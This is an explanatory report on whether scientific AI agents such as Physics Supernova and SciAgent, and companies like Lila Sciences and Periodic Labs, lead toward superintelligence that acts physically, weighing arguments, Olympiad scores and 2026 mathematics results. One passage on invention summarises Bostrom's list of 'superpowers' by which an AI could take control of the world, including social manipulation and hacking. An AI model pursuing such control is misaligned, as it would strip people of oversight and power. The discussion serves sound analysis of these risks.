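# Whether agent systems for scientific reasoning point toward superintelligence that acts in the physical world

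## What are scientific agent systems, and what has been claimed for them?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In its simplest use, it takes a question and writes an answer in one go. An agent system runs the same model in a loop, where it plans a step, calls a tool such as a search engine or a piece of code, reads the result and continues from there. A scientific agent is an agent system built or used for scientific work, which ranges from solving set problems to running experiments.

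Since 2025, some researchers and several well-funded companies have described scientific agents as a step toward superintelligence. Some of them mean a superintelligence that acts in the physical world as well as answering questions about it. Whether they are right depends on both what an agent can work out and what it can bring about, which are easy to confuse. For example, a system might find the recipe for a better battery overnight but have no means of making the battery.

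### The agent loop

The best-known wording of the claim comes from *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent for solving theory problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students. A "manager" model (Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025) receives the problem and a small set of tools. In each round it writes a few sentences about what it needs to find and which tool would help, then writes code that calls the tool. The output goes into a record that the manager uses in the next round. The manager chooses the order of the steps, and the loop runs until every sub-question has an answer. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, for reasoning and acting.

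One of the 2025 problems asks about the distribution of mass in a galaxy, and to solve it a contestant has to read the positions of three peaks off a graph. The correct readings are 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 megahertz. When the manager model looked at the graph directly, along with the problem's other images, it read 0.050, 0.160 and 0.280 in three attempts out of five, and did little better in the other two. The first of those readings is two thirds too large, and a model answering only once would use all three in its calculation.

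In the agent system, the manager calls an image tool instead. The tool passes a high-resolution copy of the graph to a second model that only measures it and returns the readings as text. In four out of five attempts, the reading for every peak was within 0.01 megahertz of its true value. In the fifth, the tool misread the graph about as badly as the manager had. The manager can also send its working to a reviewing tool, another model instructed to assume that the solution contains a mistake and to look for wrong signs, inconsistent units and missing steps. The manager then uses the review to revise its working.

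Tools can also supply plain facts. The agent was asked for the specific enthalpy of water, a measure of its heat content, at a certain high pressure and temperature. Using the same underlying model both times, it answered 3,046 kilojoules per kilogram without a reference tool and 2,869.0 with access to WolframAlpha, a computational reference service. The accepted value is 2,868.6.

The loop does not suit every kind of problem. *SciAgent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for physics but not for Olympiad mathematics, because a long proof tends to reach the limit on how much text a model can process at once before any useful feedback arrives. For mathematics, one model drafts a whole solution, another improves it and a third checks it.

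The loop works the same way whatever tool the agent calls. In Physics Supernova the tools are an image reader and a critic, but they could equally be a furnace or an X-ray source. This is probably the most concrete link between reasoning agents and the physical world, though it only concerns how the parts connect and doesn't show how well the agent would run the furnace.

### Two different targets

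Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, quoted in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), requires a mind that far exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher bar. It reserves the word for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts, and measures that system against the best that a well-coordinated group, drawn from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve.

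Bostrom's definition concerns cognition and does not mention physical abilities. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which grades AI systems by level, does include them. To reach its top level, a system must clearly outperform teams of experts on every family of tasks, continue to improve itself, and achieve "near-saturation of coordination and embodiment metrics". By that definition, a system that reasoned perfectly but handled objects badly would not be superintelligent. Asking whether superintelligence can act in the physical world also becomes rather empty, because the definition requires that ability. The cognitive definition is more useful here because it leaves that question open.

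Scientific superintelligence is a newer term and a narrower goal. In *The scientific sprint*, an article by Brodsky for IBM, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, chief executive of Lila Sciences, defined it as the ability to carry out the scientific method better than humans can "at every step of the process". A system could meet that standard and still be bad at negotiating a contract or winning an election. But the narrower goal is more demanding in one respect, because running an experiment is a step of the scientific method. A scientific superintelligence therefore needs some way to get experiments done, while a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could exist without access to a laboratory. Achieving one would not guarantee the other. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* proposes a similar adaptation of the term for computer security.

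Von Maltzahn's definition is demanding because it covers "every step." Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that AI can do one of those steps, proposing something that contradicts accepted knowledge. In a post that Brodsky quotes, Wolf predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" and gave Copernicus as an example of the kind of scientist that training on existing knowledge would not produce. If Wolf is right, agents could speed up most steps of research and still not meet von Maltzahn's definition.

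### The Physics Supernova claim

Qiu and colleagues write in the last sentence of their September 2025 paper that the success of the agent system shows the potential of such systems for scientific reasoning and "further implies their potential for developing super intelligence that embeds into the real ...".

Qiu and colleagues make this claim only in that one sentence. They give no argument for it and do not explain what "embeds" would involve. They come closest to a premise in their introduction, where they call a deep grounding in physics a "critical foundation" for AI that is entering the physical world and advancing toward superintelligence. Physics may well be such a foundation, but a system may also need much else, such as motor skill, equipment, or permission to use it. Showing that an agent has a grounding in physics does not show that it is close to having the rest.

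The evidence also covers only working out answers, not acting in the physical world. The agent took the theory part of the Olympiad, where its average score would have ranked 14th among 406 contestants. The competition also has an experimental part, worth 20 of its 50 points, in which contestants plan and carry out measurements. The team left this part out, partly because they had limited access to the instruments, and wrote that AI systems of the time still failed at operating instruments with robots. They are much more careful in the body of the paper than in its ending, suggesting simulated experiments as a stand-in but calling tests on real instruments "essential ultimately".

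The sentence can be taken to mean that success at reasoning about the physical world is evidence of future success at acting in it, which is the more substantive reading. The modest reading is that agents with tools do better at physics than models alone, and that someone building a superintelligence that acts in the world will probably use agents. Few people would dispute the modest reading, and no experiment could do much to refute it.

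Li and colleagues show how much these claims depend on word choice. Two months later, with results from the same kind of competition, they called their system "a concrete step toward generalistic scientific intelligence", meaning coherent, expert-level reasoning across disciplines. That phrase refers to neither superhuman ability nor the physical world. Their conclusion is more modest even though their evidence comes from mathematics and chemistry as well as physics.

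### The companies

Lila Sciences, started in 2023 by Flagship Pioneering, an investment firm that creates its own companies, makes the most ambitious use of the vocabulary. *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (Beam, 2026), by Lila's chief technology officer, says the company aims to build scientific superintelligence by running autonomous experiments that produce new data for training AI. Its laboratories, which Lila calls AI Science Factories, are meant to let AI propose experiments, run them and learn from the results in a continuous loop. In April 2026, Lila Sciences' *Scientific Superintelligence* (2026) went further, comparing the present moment to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the world chess champion, this time "for all of science".

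Lila has a large commercial interest in the phrase "scientific superintelligence." According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a profile of a competitor, Lila had raised about $550 million by October 2025, at a valuation above $1.3 billion. Beam's post prints the phrase with a trademark sign.

The competitor, Periodic Labs, promises an "AI scientist". Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led a large project on predicting new crystals at Google DeepMind, founded the company in 2025 with $300 million of seed funding. By March 2026 it was reportedly in talks that would value it at $7 billion. Its first laboratory mixes and heats powders to make new solid materials, a task Cubuk has compared, in the dexterity it requires, to the work of coffee-making robots in airports. The company's stated long-term goal is a superconductor (a material that carries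 current without resistance) that works at higher temperatures than today's. Meanwhile, it sells its models to manufacturers, reportedly including some in the semiconductor industry. Its first model, Periodic Neon, came out in September 2026 and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal how the atoms in a material are arranged.

Periodic's account of why it needs a laboratory is hard to reconcile with the Physics Supernova sentence. Periodic wrote in its launch statement, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), that "Intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient", and that its laboratories are meant to give its AI scientists "the tools to act". Cubuk told Physics Today, in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), that in solid-state physics "theory and simulations are not enough". Fedus went further in an October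 2026 podcast, arguing that even a superintelligent system that could survey all human knowledge would remain stuck at the stage of thinking if it could not put its ideas into practice. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarised the podcast in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026).

The firms with the most money behind AI science argue that good reasoning does not by itself lead to results in the physical world, and they offer to supply what is missing. They have an interest in this claim, since a company that has paid for a laboratory benefits if laboratories are seen as necessary. Investors can be looser with the terms. *Periodic Labs*, a page on Radical Ventures' own site, describes the company as building "scientific superintelligence", while the launch statement refers to an AI scientist.

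The third company has the most misleading name. Physical Superintelligence launched in September 2026 with $58 million, and it builds AI physicists, not robots. Its system, Emmy, takes its name from the mathematician Emmy Noether. By the company's description, as Pulse 2.0 relays it in *Physical Superintelligence Raises $58 Million Seed To Build AI Physics Lab*, Emmy models physical systems, breaks research questions into hypotheses that it can check, and tests them in parallel with the help of a stock of simulations. One of the founders, in The Innermost Loop's *Physical Superintelligence*, promises far more: a "factory for physical superintelligence" that will reason like a theorist, test like an experimentalist and carry breakthroughs through to deployment. The same post discloses a board seat and a financial interest. (A different company, Physical Intelligence, does work on robots. It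 raised $600 million in 2025, according to the *Physical Intelligence Inc* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.)

### Four degrees of physical action

"Acting in the physical world" means very different things in these statements. It helps to separate four degrees of physical action, because the evidence may be strong for one and close to nil for another.

The least direct way for an agent system to affect the physical world is to advise people who act. In its early work on data centers, Physical Superintelligence hopes to improve cooling, power and electrical flows before a facility is built, starting with a large site in Texas, Semafor reported in *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026). The agent needs no body, but it depends entirely on engineers and contractors who are willing to take its advice and able to build. The advice may also be bad. Matt Pines, a co-founder,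 told Semafor that the system includes checks to catch the AI when it is "extremely confident and completely wrong".

An agent can also operate connected equipment, meaning machines that already take instructions from a computer. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes an agent from Arun Bansil's team at Northeastern University that sets up and runs X-ray experiments, changing course partway through when necessary. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, an agent called AutoLabs translates a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot that researchers use to study battery materials (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026). Designing those steps can otherwise take scientists and engineers weeks. In this kind of work, the machine is already in place and accessible to the software, and an engineer has chosen the range of possible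 actions in advance.

Robots are harder to control in places that haven't been prepared for them. In one experimental problem from the 2021 Physics Olympiad, for example, contestants received a circuit board and had to measure its electronic components. A robot doing the same at a bench that wasn't set up for it would have to recognise the leads, connect them without breaking anything and notice when a contact was loose. Building sites and hospital wards are even more difficult places for a robot to work than a bench like this.

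Directing industry at scale means deciding what mines, factories and power plants produce, and getting them to produce it. Periodic said in its launch statement that better superconductors could lead to power grids with minimal losses. That would require finding the material, making thousands of kilometres of cable from it, and persuading utilities to replace their old cables. "We don't plan to manufacture drugs or commercialize clean energy solutions ourselves," von Maltzahn of Lila told Brodsky. Lila plans to work with established companies that can turn discoveries into products.

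An agent does not have to pass through these degrees in order. A system that only gives advice could change the world more than one that controls a robot arm, if enough people with factories follow the advice. An agent that runs an X-ray source very well may be no closer to being able to walk across a room.

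## Why might skill at science lead to power over the physical world?

Qiu and colleagues did not explain how solving physics problems would lead to a superintelligence that acts in the physical world. Other writers have offered several explanations, and most fit one of four arguments. The first is that whoever can predict a physical system may be able to control it. The second is that training on research may build abilities that are useful everywhere. The third is that an agent connected to instruments is already acting on the physical world. The fourth is that a superhuman researcher could invent the robots and factories it lacks. A finding that refutes one of these arguments may not affect another, so each needs its own list of premises.

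### What a physics score can show

In this report, a superintelligence is physical if it can bring about results in the physical world by any means. Skill at physics is necessary for physical superintelligence if no system could be physically superintelligent without it, and sufficient if every system with the skill would be. It is evidence if a line of research that produces the skill is more likely to end in physical superintelligence than one that doesn't. These three relationships are easy to confuse. For example, being able to read is necessary for a surgeon, but a hospital that learns a stranger can read has learned almost nothing about whether to let them operate.

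In the abstract of the Physics Supernova paper, Qiu and colleagues write that AI systems that aspire to real-world intelligence "must therefore demonstrate strong physics problem solving abilities". A superintelligence would meet this requirement by definition, since solving physics problems is a cognitive task. The paper's closing sentence goes further, and is most naturally read as a claim about evidence.

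The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same success would be if agent systems were not on the way to physical superintelligence. In a made-up example, someone starts with a 10% chance that they are on the way and considers good physics scores certain in that case. Seeing good scores should raise that 10% to only about 11% if the scores were 90% likely anyway, but to about 36% if they were just 20% likely otherwise.

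The Olympiad result is probably closer to the 11% case. A theory exam requires only text and pictures, so a system can do well on it without being able to act on anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the agent loop averaged 21.4 points out of 30, enough for 30th place, and the loop and its tools added 2.1 points. The sentence can therefore support a claim of necessity, in a rather empty sense, and provide some weak evidence, but it can't support a claim of sufficiency.

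### Knowledge: from prediction to control

1. AI will predict physical systems better than people can.
2. Its predictions will cover what happens when it acts, and not only what happens when it watches.
3. It will have the means to take the actions that its predictions favour.

Qiu and colleagues hint at this argument when they write that the abstractions of physics underpin the "explanation, prediction, and control of physical systems". The physicist David Deutsch makes a much bolder version of it in *Constructor Theory* (2012), which attempts to restate physics in terms of which transformations are possible. He argues that, with the right knowledge, any task the laws of nature don't forbid can be done to any accuracy short of perfection. If some obstacle had to remain no matter what anyone knew, that fact would itself be a law of nature, and the task would be forbidden after all.

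Deutsch calls the remaining obstacles "parochial", and his examples are a lack of knowledge and a lack of wealth. That may be the right word in fundamental physics, but these obstacles largely determine whether a particular AI will have power over the physical world in a particular decade. An AI that knows exactly how to make an advanced computer chip still can't make one without a chip factory, even though the lack of a factory is only a parochial obstacle.

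A theorem also links prediction and control, but in the opposite direction, from control to prediction. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads to the next state with some fixed probability. The agent receives goals of up to n sub-goals in sequence. For example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if its chance of success on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

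They proved that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can reconstruct how its world works. The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Its choice between two incompatible sub-goals gives away which one is likelier to succeed, and enough of these choices pin down the probability P that a given action leads to a given state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an outcome has a probability of one half and the agent does at least 80% as well as the best possible one, this gives an error of at most 0.25 for an agent that can handle 11 sub-goals and 0.08 for one that can handle 101. No procedure can recover a useful model from the choices of agents that pursue only immediate results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the agent sees only in part, and to less general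 agents.

So an agent that is good at reaching many long-term goals must have learned to predict its world. The theorem doesn't show that an agent which predicts its world can reach its goals. The agent's model also covers what its own actions do, and learning that may be nothing like learning to solve a written problem about a galaxy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise includes "how its actions influence future outcomes" among the things an agent must learn, and notes that researchers use the term "world model" for everything from video generators to simulators. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true in a laboratory where glass breaks.

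Someone may be able to predict an event but not control it, for two reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has an example of each. First, the sign used to predict the event may not cause it. A barometer reading predicts a storm because air pressure affects both, so moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Second, people may be unable to change the cause, as with the moon's gravity, which causes the tides.

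Experiments can fix the barometer problem. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) argues that a model trained on passively collected data learns correlations, and that it must interact with the world, or with a reliable causal model of it, to learn what happens when someone disturbs a system. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction by experiment, before anyone had equations from which to deduce it. (Duraisamy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which is less convincing because they concern what formal systems can prove and limit human physicists' mathematics just as much.) But experiments don't solve the moon problem, so the knowledge argument depends mostly on having the means to act.

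The argument would be seriously weakened if AI had predicted outcomes in some field better than experts for years while people remained no better at producing the results they wanted. Weather comes close, since forecasts have improved for decades but people still can't steer hurricanes. A defender can fairly reply that chemistry is a better guide, because chemists can mix the substances they make predictions about.

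### Training: research as a school for general ability

1. Research demands abilities that today's models lack.
2. Developers can train models on research at a large scale, with feedback good enough to reward those abilities.
3. Abilities learned in research carry over to other work.
4. That other work includes acting in the physical world.

Shashwat Goel argues in *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, a November 2025 essay, that scientific discovery, which most people see as a use for superintelligence, is also the way to reach it. Goel lists five abilities that research demands and that the models of 2025 lacked: planning and carrying out long projects, adapting to new findings, reasoning about uncertainty, learning from few examples, and exploring out of curiosity. Scientists can't rely on trial and error, because experiments take time and money and because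 testing enough ideas at random would produce mostly false findings. But the models Goel consulted about research tended to propose far too many experiments for each hypothesis.

Training on huge amounts of general text from the internet gave language models abilities well beyond those of models tuned for a single task, and Goel hopes research can be the next general source of training. Research and running a company both require long-term planning under uncertainty, but scientists can design experiments to find out what would have happened under a different choice, which companies can rarely do. Scientific results are also much easier to check than to discover, and the literature is large and open. Goel also thinks rewarding a model for finding the truth is less dangerous than rewarding it for profit.

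Goel argues that a model benefits from what it learns by doing science of any kind. If the essay is right, a model trained on polymer chemistry would become more capable in general even if it never worked on AI. In the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI speeds up AI research and so produces still better AI.

Goel sees several obstacles to training AI to do science, and writes, "I have little clarity on what the training loop even looks like." Most science needs laboratories or human subjects, so researchers can't do it in simulation. Even where simulation works, training would take many orders of magnitude more computing power and time than anyone had used by 2025, partly because the result of a long project arrives so late. Nobody knows how to turn the literature into exercises, and papers are poor training material because they give their main insights on the first page and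 leave out most of the failed attempts.

Nearly all of this counts against the premise that developers can train on research at scale. The essay also leaves a tension unresolved. Research would teach a model to learn from few examples because experiments are scarce, but that scarcity means experiments can't supply the many examples that current training methods need.

Lila Sciences proposes to make experiments less scarce. Beam argues that the field has run out of internet data and needs a new source that is "evergreen, information-dense, and verifiable". In mathematics and programming, software can often check a model's answer, and developers use the result as a reward in training. Most of science has no such software. Lila Sciences' *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* describes the company's laboratories as a way to do this checking, with the outcome of each experiment serving as the reward.

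Beam reports that Lila has already produced trillions of tokens, the word fragments used to measure training text, compared with about 15 trillion for the whole internet. This total is a poor measure of how much information came from the instruments. It includes "scientific reasoning" as well as data, and Lila counts hypotheses and interpretations among the things that generate tokens. A model can write thousands of tokens about a single measurement.

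Lila also claims that its model's gains in reasoning, tool use and experimental design "transfer broadly" across the sciences. The company lists ten areas, from DNA and proteins to coatings and catalysts, all in biology, chemistry or materials science. Transfer from enzymes to coatings would be valuable, but it would not show that the model had become better at handling a cluttered room or planning a power station.

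The training argument depends most on this transfer of ability, since without it the training would only produce a good scientist. A fair test would give two models the same amount of further training, one on research and the other on a mixture of other long tasks. If the research-trained model then did better only at research, the argument would fail. Experiments with robots are relevant to the final premise, because a model could apply its planning ability to office work and still be clumsy at physical tasks.

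### Equipment: instruments as tools

1. More and more laboratory and factory machines take instructions from software.
2. An agent that can call a software tool can also call one of these machines.
3. Running the machine is a physical action.
4. Connected machines will come to cover most of the physical work that matters.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. The agents at Northeastern and Pacific Northwest already prepare or run experiments on real equipment. But those premises establish very little by themselves, since a thermostat also acts physically when it turns on the heating. The argument depends on how far the connected machines will reach. Lila Sciences wants to standardise how agents communicate with instruments, so that every new laboratory joins a single system. This would extend the agents' reach, but only to machines that someone has bought, installed and supplied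 with samples.

In *Frontier Systems for the Physical World*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hsu (2026) predicts that robots and automated laboratories will improve each other. Robots that get better at grasping objects and handling liquids will let the laboratories run more kinds of experiment, and the laboratories will supply data and materials for better robots. Hsu's firm invests in technology companies, and the essay does not measure how strong either effect is.

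The same essay gives two good reasons for caution. First, an agent can usually undo a mistake in software, but it cannot undo dropping a beaker. Second, small error rates compound over a long procedure. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time, assuming that one failure ruins the task. An agent that does very well in a demonstration of one instrument may therefore still need a person nearby all day.

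Trials on real laboratory equipment could provide fairly direct evidence against the argument. If models kept improving but still needed as many human interventions per hundred experiments, or if agents only ever worked with machines that engineers had specially prepared for them, then connecting more equipment would not be leading to general physical ability.

### Invention: designing what is missing

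1. AI will become better at research and engineering than the best human teams.
2. People, or the AI itself, will apply that ability to AI, robots and manufacturing.
3. The new designs will become working machines quickly and in large numbers.
4. The AI, or people who follow its advice, will decide what those machines do.

This is the oldest of the four arguments and has the most far-reaching conclusion. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". He expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology people could already foresee, including advanced weapons and molecular manufacturing, which would build objects with atomic precision. Its power would come from these technologies and its superior planning.

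In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed technology research as one of six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. That is a far higher standard than winning an Olympiad gold medal, or even being the world's best physicist.

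The system does not need a body at first, because it could write designs for people to build, at least until robots could take over. It may not even need goals of its own, since people could also build the inventions of a purely explanatory system, like the non-agentic "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading group quotes, doubts that much more intelligence must bring much more power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans great power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before it had no such effect, and suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. A member of the reading group similarly argued that changes in human intelligence don't explain the huge growth in human capabilities over the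 last 20,000 years. People accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge, which helps Bostrom's case, but it doesn't start with the tools.

A common forecast begins with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software very rapidly with little new hardware. An industrial explosion follows, in which AI and robots build more robots and factories. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this sequence gets a lot of attention. The post replies to Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* against putting research first. They cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as influential proponents of the view they reject.

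Erdil and Barnett say that most of a researcher's work depends on acting independently, working with images and other kinds of input, and staying coherent over long projects, rather than on reasoning. They argue that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs in the economy. If so, automated science and automated industry would arrive together because the same general improvements produce both. Skill at science would then be a sign of approaching physical power but not its cause. However, their argument is about the whole job. AI could become superhuman at the reasoning part of research well before it can do the rest, and that might be enough to speed up robot design.

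The premise that designs can be turned into machines needs the most support. It can fail at any physical bottleneck, a step whose speed depends on matter, equipment or waiting time rather than on thinking. Evidence of such a failure would be a large rise in the number of good designs produced by AI with hardly any fall in the time from finished design to volume production.

### Putting numbers on the premises

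Each argument needs all of its premises to be true, which makes it less likely to hold than people tend to expect. If an argument has four premises, and each has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. (All the probabilities from here on are invented.) Someone who finds every premise quite convincing should still think the argument is more likely than not to fail somewhere.

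Assuming that the earlier premises are true can change the probability of a later one. If AI became better at engineering than the best human teams, people would almost certainly use it to design robots, so the second premise of the invention argument might deserve a probability of 0.95 rather than 0.8. Multiplying probabilities without this adjustment makes almost any long argument look very unlikely.

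Physical superintelligence could also come about some other way, so its probability could be higher than 0.41. If two independent arguments each have a 0.41 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.59 × 0.59), or about 0.65. With four such arguments, it is about 0.88. Having several routes therefore seems to make the conclusion likely after all.

But these four arguments aren't independent. If they have a premise in common, they all fail when it fails, and the total can never exceed the probability of that premise. The effect is large even if all the other premises are independent:

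| Premises that all four arguments share | Chance that at least one argument succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| One | 0.75 |
| Two | 0.63 |
| Three | 0.51 |
| All four | 0.41 |

The real arguments come close to sharing at least one premise, which is that a system that knows what to do will be able to get it done in the physical world and at scale. The knowledge argument requires the means to act, the equipment argument requires machines that can do most physical work, and the invention argument requires factories that can turn designs into products. The training argument ends with a capable planner, which also needs something to carry out its plans. Someone who gives the shared premise a probability of one half can't raise the probability of the conclusion above one half by adding more arguments that depend on it.

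## What do exam and mathematics results show?

Exams and mathematics problems test how well an AI system can reason, but not whether it can get anything done in the physical world. They are still relevant because the claim about superintelligence was made alongside an exam result, and AI's most impressive achievements since then have been in mathematics.

### The 2025 physics exam

Qiu and colleagues ran Physics Supernova five times on each of the three theory problems in the 2025 Physics Olympiad. Human markers, including former Olympiad medallists, graded the answers with the official marking scheme, which gives credit for individual steps as well as final answers. The organisers released the problems that July, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

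The agent averaged 23.5 points out of 30, a little above the gold medallists' median theory score of 22.8. But the lowest theory score among the gold medallists was 19.4, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was well within the gold range even without the agent. The team also tested the agent with one tool removed at a time.

| Version | Average score out of 30 | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 21.4 | 1.1 |
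| Agent without the reviewing tool | 22.4 | 0.6 |
| Agent without the image tool | 22.8 | 0.6 |
| Full agent | 23.5 | 0.8 |

The agent scored 0.7 points lower without the image tool, but this could be chance, since each version was run only five times and the standard error of the difference is about 0.45. The tool clearly helped on the galaxy problem, where the agent scored 9.02 out of 10 with it and 8.58 without it, and scores barely varied between runs. On a question about popping champagne corks, the full agent did slightly worse than the model alone.

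The base model alone earned about nine tenths of the agent's score. That comparison slightly understates what the tools contributed, because the last few points on an exam are the hardest to get. The model alone dropped 8.6 points, and the agent recovered about a quarter of them. Even so, the result is stronger evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro than about agents, although the paper's closing sentences credit "agent systems".

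Nearly half of the points the full agent lost were on one part of a problem about Cox's timepiece, a clock that runs on changes in air pressure. Qiu and colleagues rated that part as new to physics Olympiads and heavy on calculation. People also found the problem hard. A score of about 5 out of 10 put a contestant in the top tenth, and the agent averaged 6.08.

The team tested the WolframAlpha reference service separately, on its own set of ten questions. With the service, the agent got nine answers right to three digits, compared with three without it. To four digits, it got six right instead of two. The team chose questions whose answers are easiest to find in a reference work, such as the energy of a particular X-ray line of copper. So the test shows that an agent can use a reference work well, which is useful but different from reasoning about physics.

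### The missing 20 points

Physics Supernova scored 23.5 of the Olympiad's 50 points (47%) without attempting the experiments, so "gold medal" describes only its performance on theory.

Qiu and colleagues discuss two kinds of experimental exam that could fill the gap. In a program-based exam, contestants run simulated experiments on a computer and analyse the data, as they did at the 2021 Asian Physics Olympiad during the pandemic. Contestants still have to design the experiment, and the organisers can include experiments that would be too expensive or dangerous for an exam hall. This format also tests an AI system's physics ability separately from its control of a robot.

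The case for testing on real instruments is that it is closer to actual research, measures what a robot can do, and shows how a system copes with unexpected events, such as an instrument failing. The last reason seems the most important, because a simulation contains only the failures its author thought to include.

### A second agent on the same exam

SciAgent, the system from Li and colleagues, took the same theory exam two months later with the same base model, and its physics component drew on the published code of Physics Supernova. Its reported score was 25.0 out of 30, but the marks printed for the parts of the first problem add up to 8.8, not the printed total of 9.6. If the parts are right, the overall score was 24.2. A language model marked the solutions, and people checked its marks but did not grade the solutions afresh. The gap between the two agents' scores is too small to mean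 much.

SciAgent had a more striking result on the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad, where it scored 264 out of 320 and the best human gold medallist scored 199. It also reached gold-medal level in two mathematics competitions, but Li and colleagues say its chemistry component had not yet reached that level. A coordinating agent sends each problem to a team of agents that the designers built for that subject, so some of the system's breadth comes from the designers.

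These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In mathematics, where progress is easiest to follow, AI systems progressed from Olympiad gold medals in mid-2025 to famous research problems in just over a year.

### Mathematics in late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers containing new results from an "internal frontier model" (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The papers cover 372 of the about 4,000 open problems that the company had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 have full solutions and another 27% have solutions to special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it received. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics.

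Six per cent is a remarkable rate for problems that had defeated specialists, and the work was cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000 counting the failures, less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

One of the October results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that all of them lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at each edge, which gets narrower further up the strip. OpenAI's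 model proved that there are none with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

This limits the gap between the actual and predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 2.8 × 10^14 primes below 10^16, and the October result allows an error of around 10^14 in the predicted count. The full hypothesis would reduce the error to around 10^8.

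The full proof came on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it while working with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge also tried to get a readable version from Claude but decided not to share the attempts, which came to more than 250,000 pages. An expert steered the model through many attempts at this proof, whereas nearly all the October results came from a simple prompt, so the October release is better evidence of what AI can do alone. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

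Famous examples can misrepresent a field, so a count is useful. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

These results strongly support the first premise of the invention argument, that AI will become better at research than the best human teams, but only in mathematics. They have had very little effect on the physical world so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. Aaronson thinks that complaining about this misunderstands how mathematics works, because the ideas in these papers will eventually have practical uses once people or AI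 models have understood them.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. This result sounds the most physical because the equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or whether the equations can break down, for example by giving an infinite speed. Real water consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so a proof that the equations break down shows where they stop describing water. It doesn't give anyone a new way to control water.

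### Why mathematics came first

Mathematicians can use a computer to check a proof very reliably and with few resources. In the programming language Lean, both the statement of a theorem and its proof are code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to understand the proof to check it.

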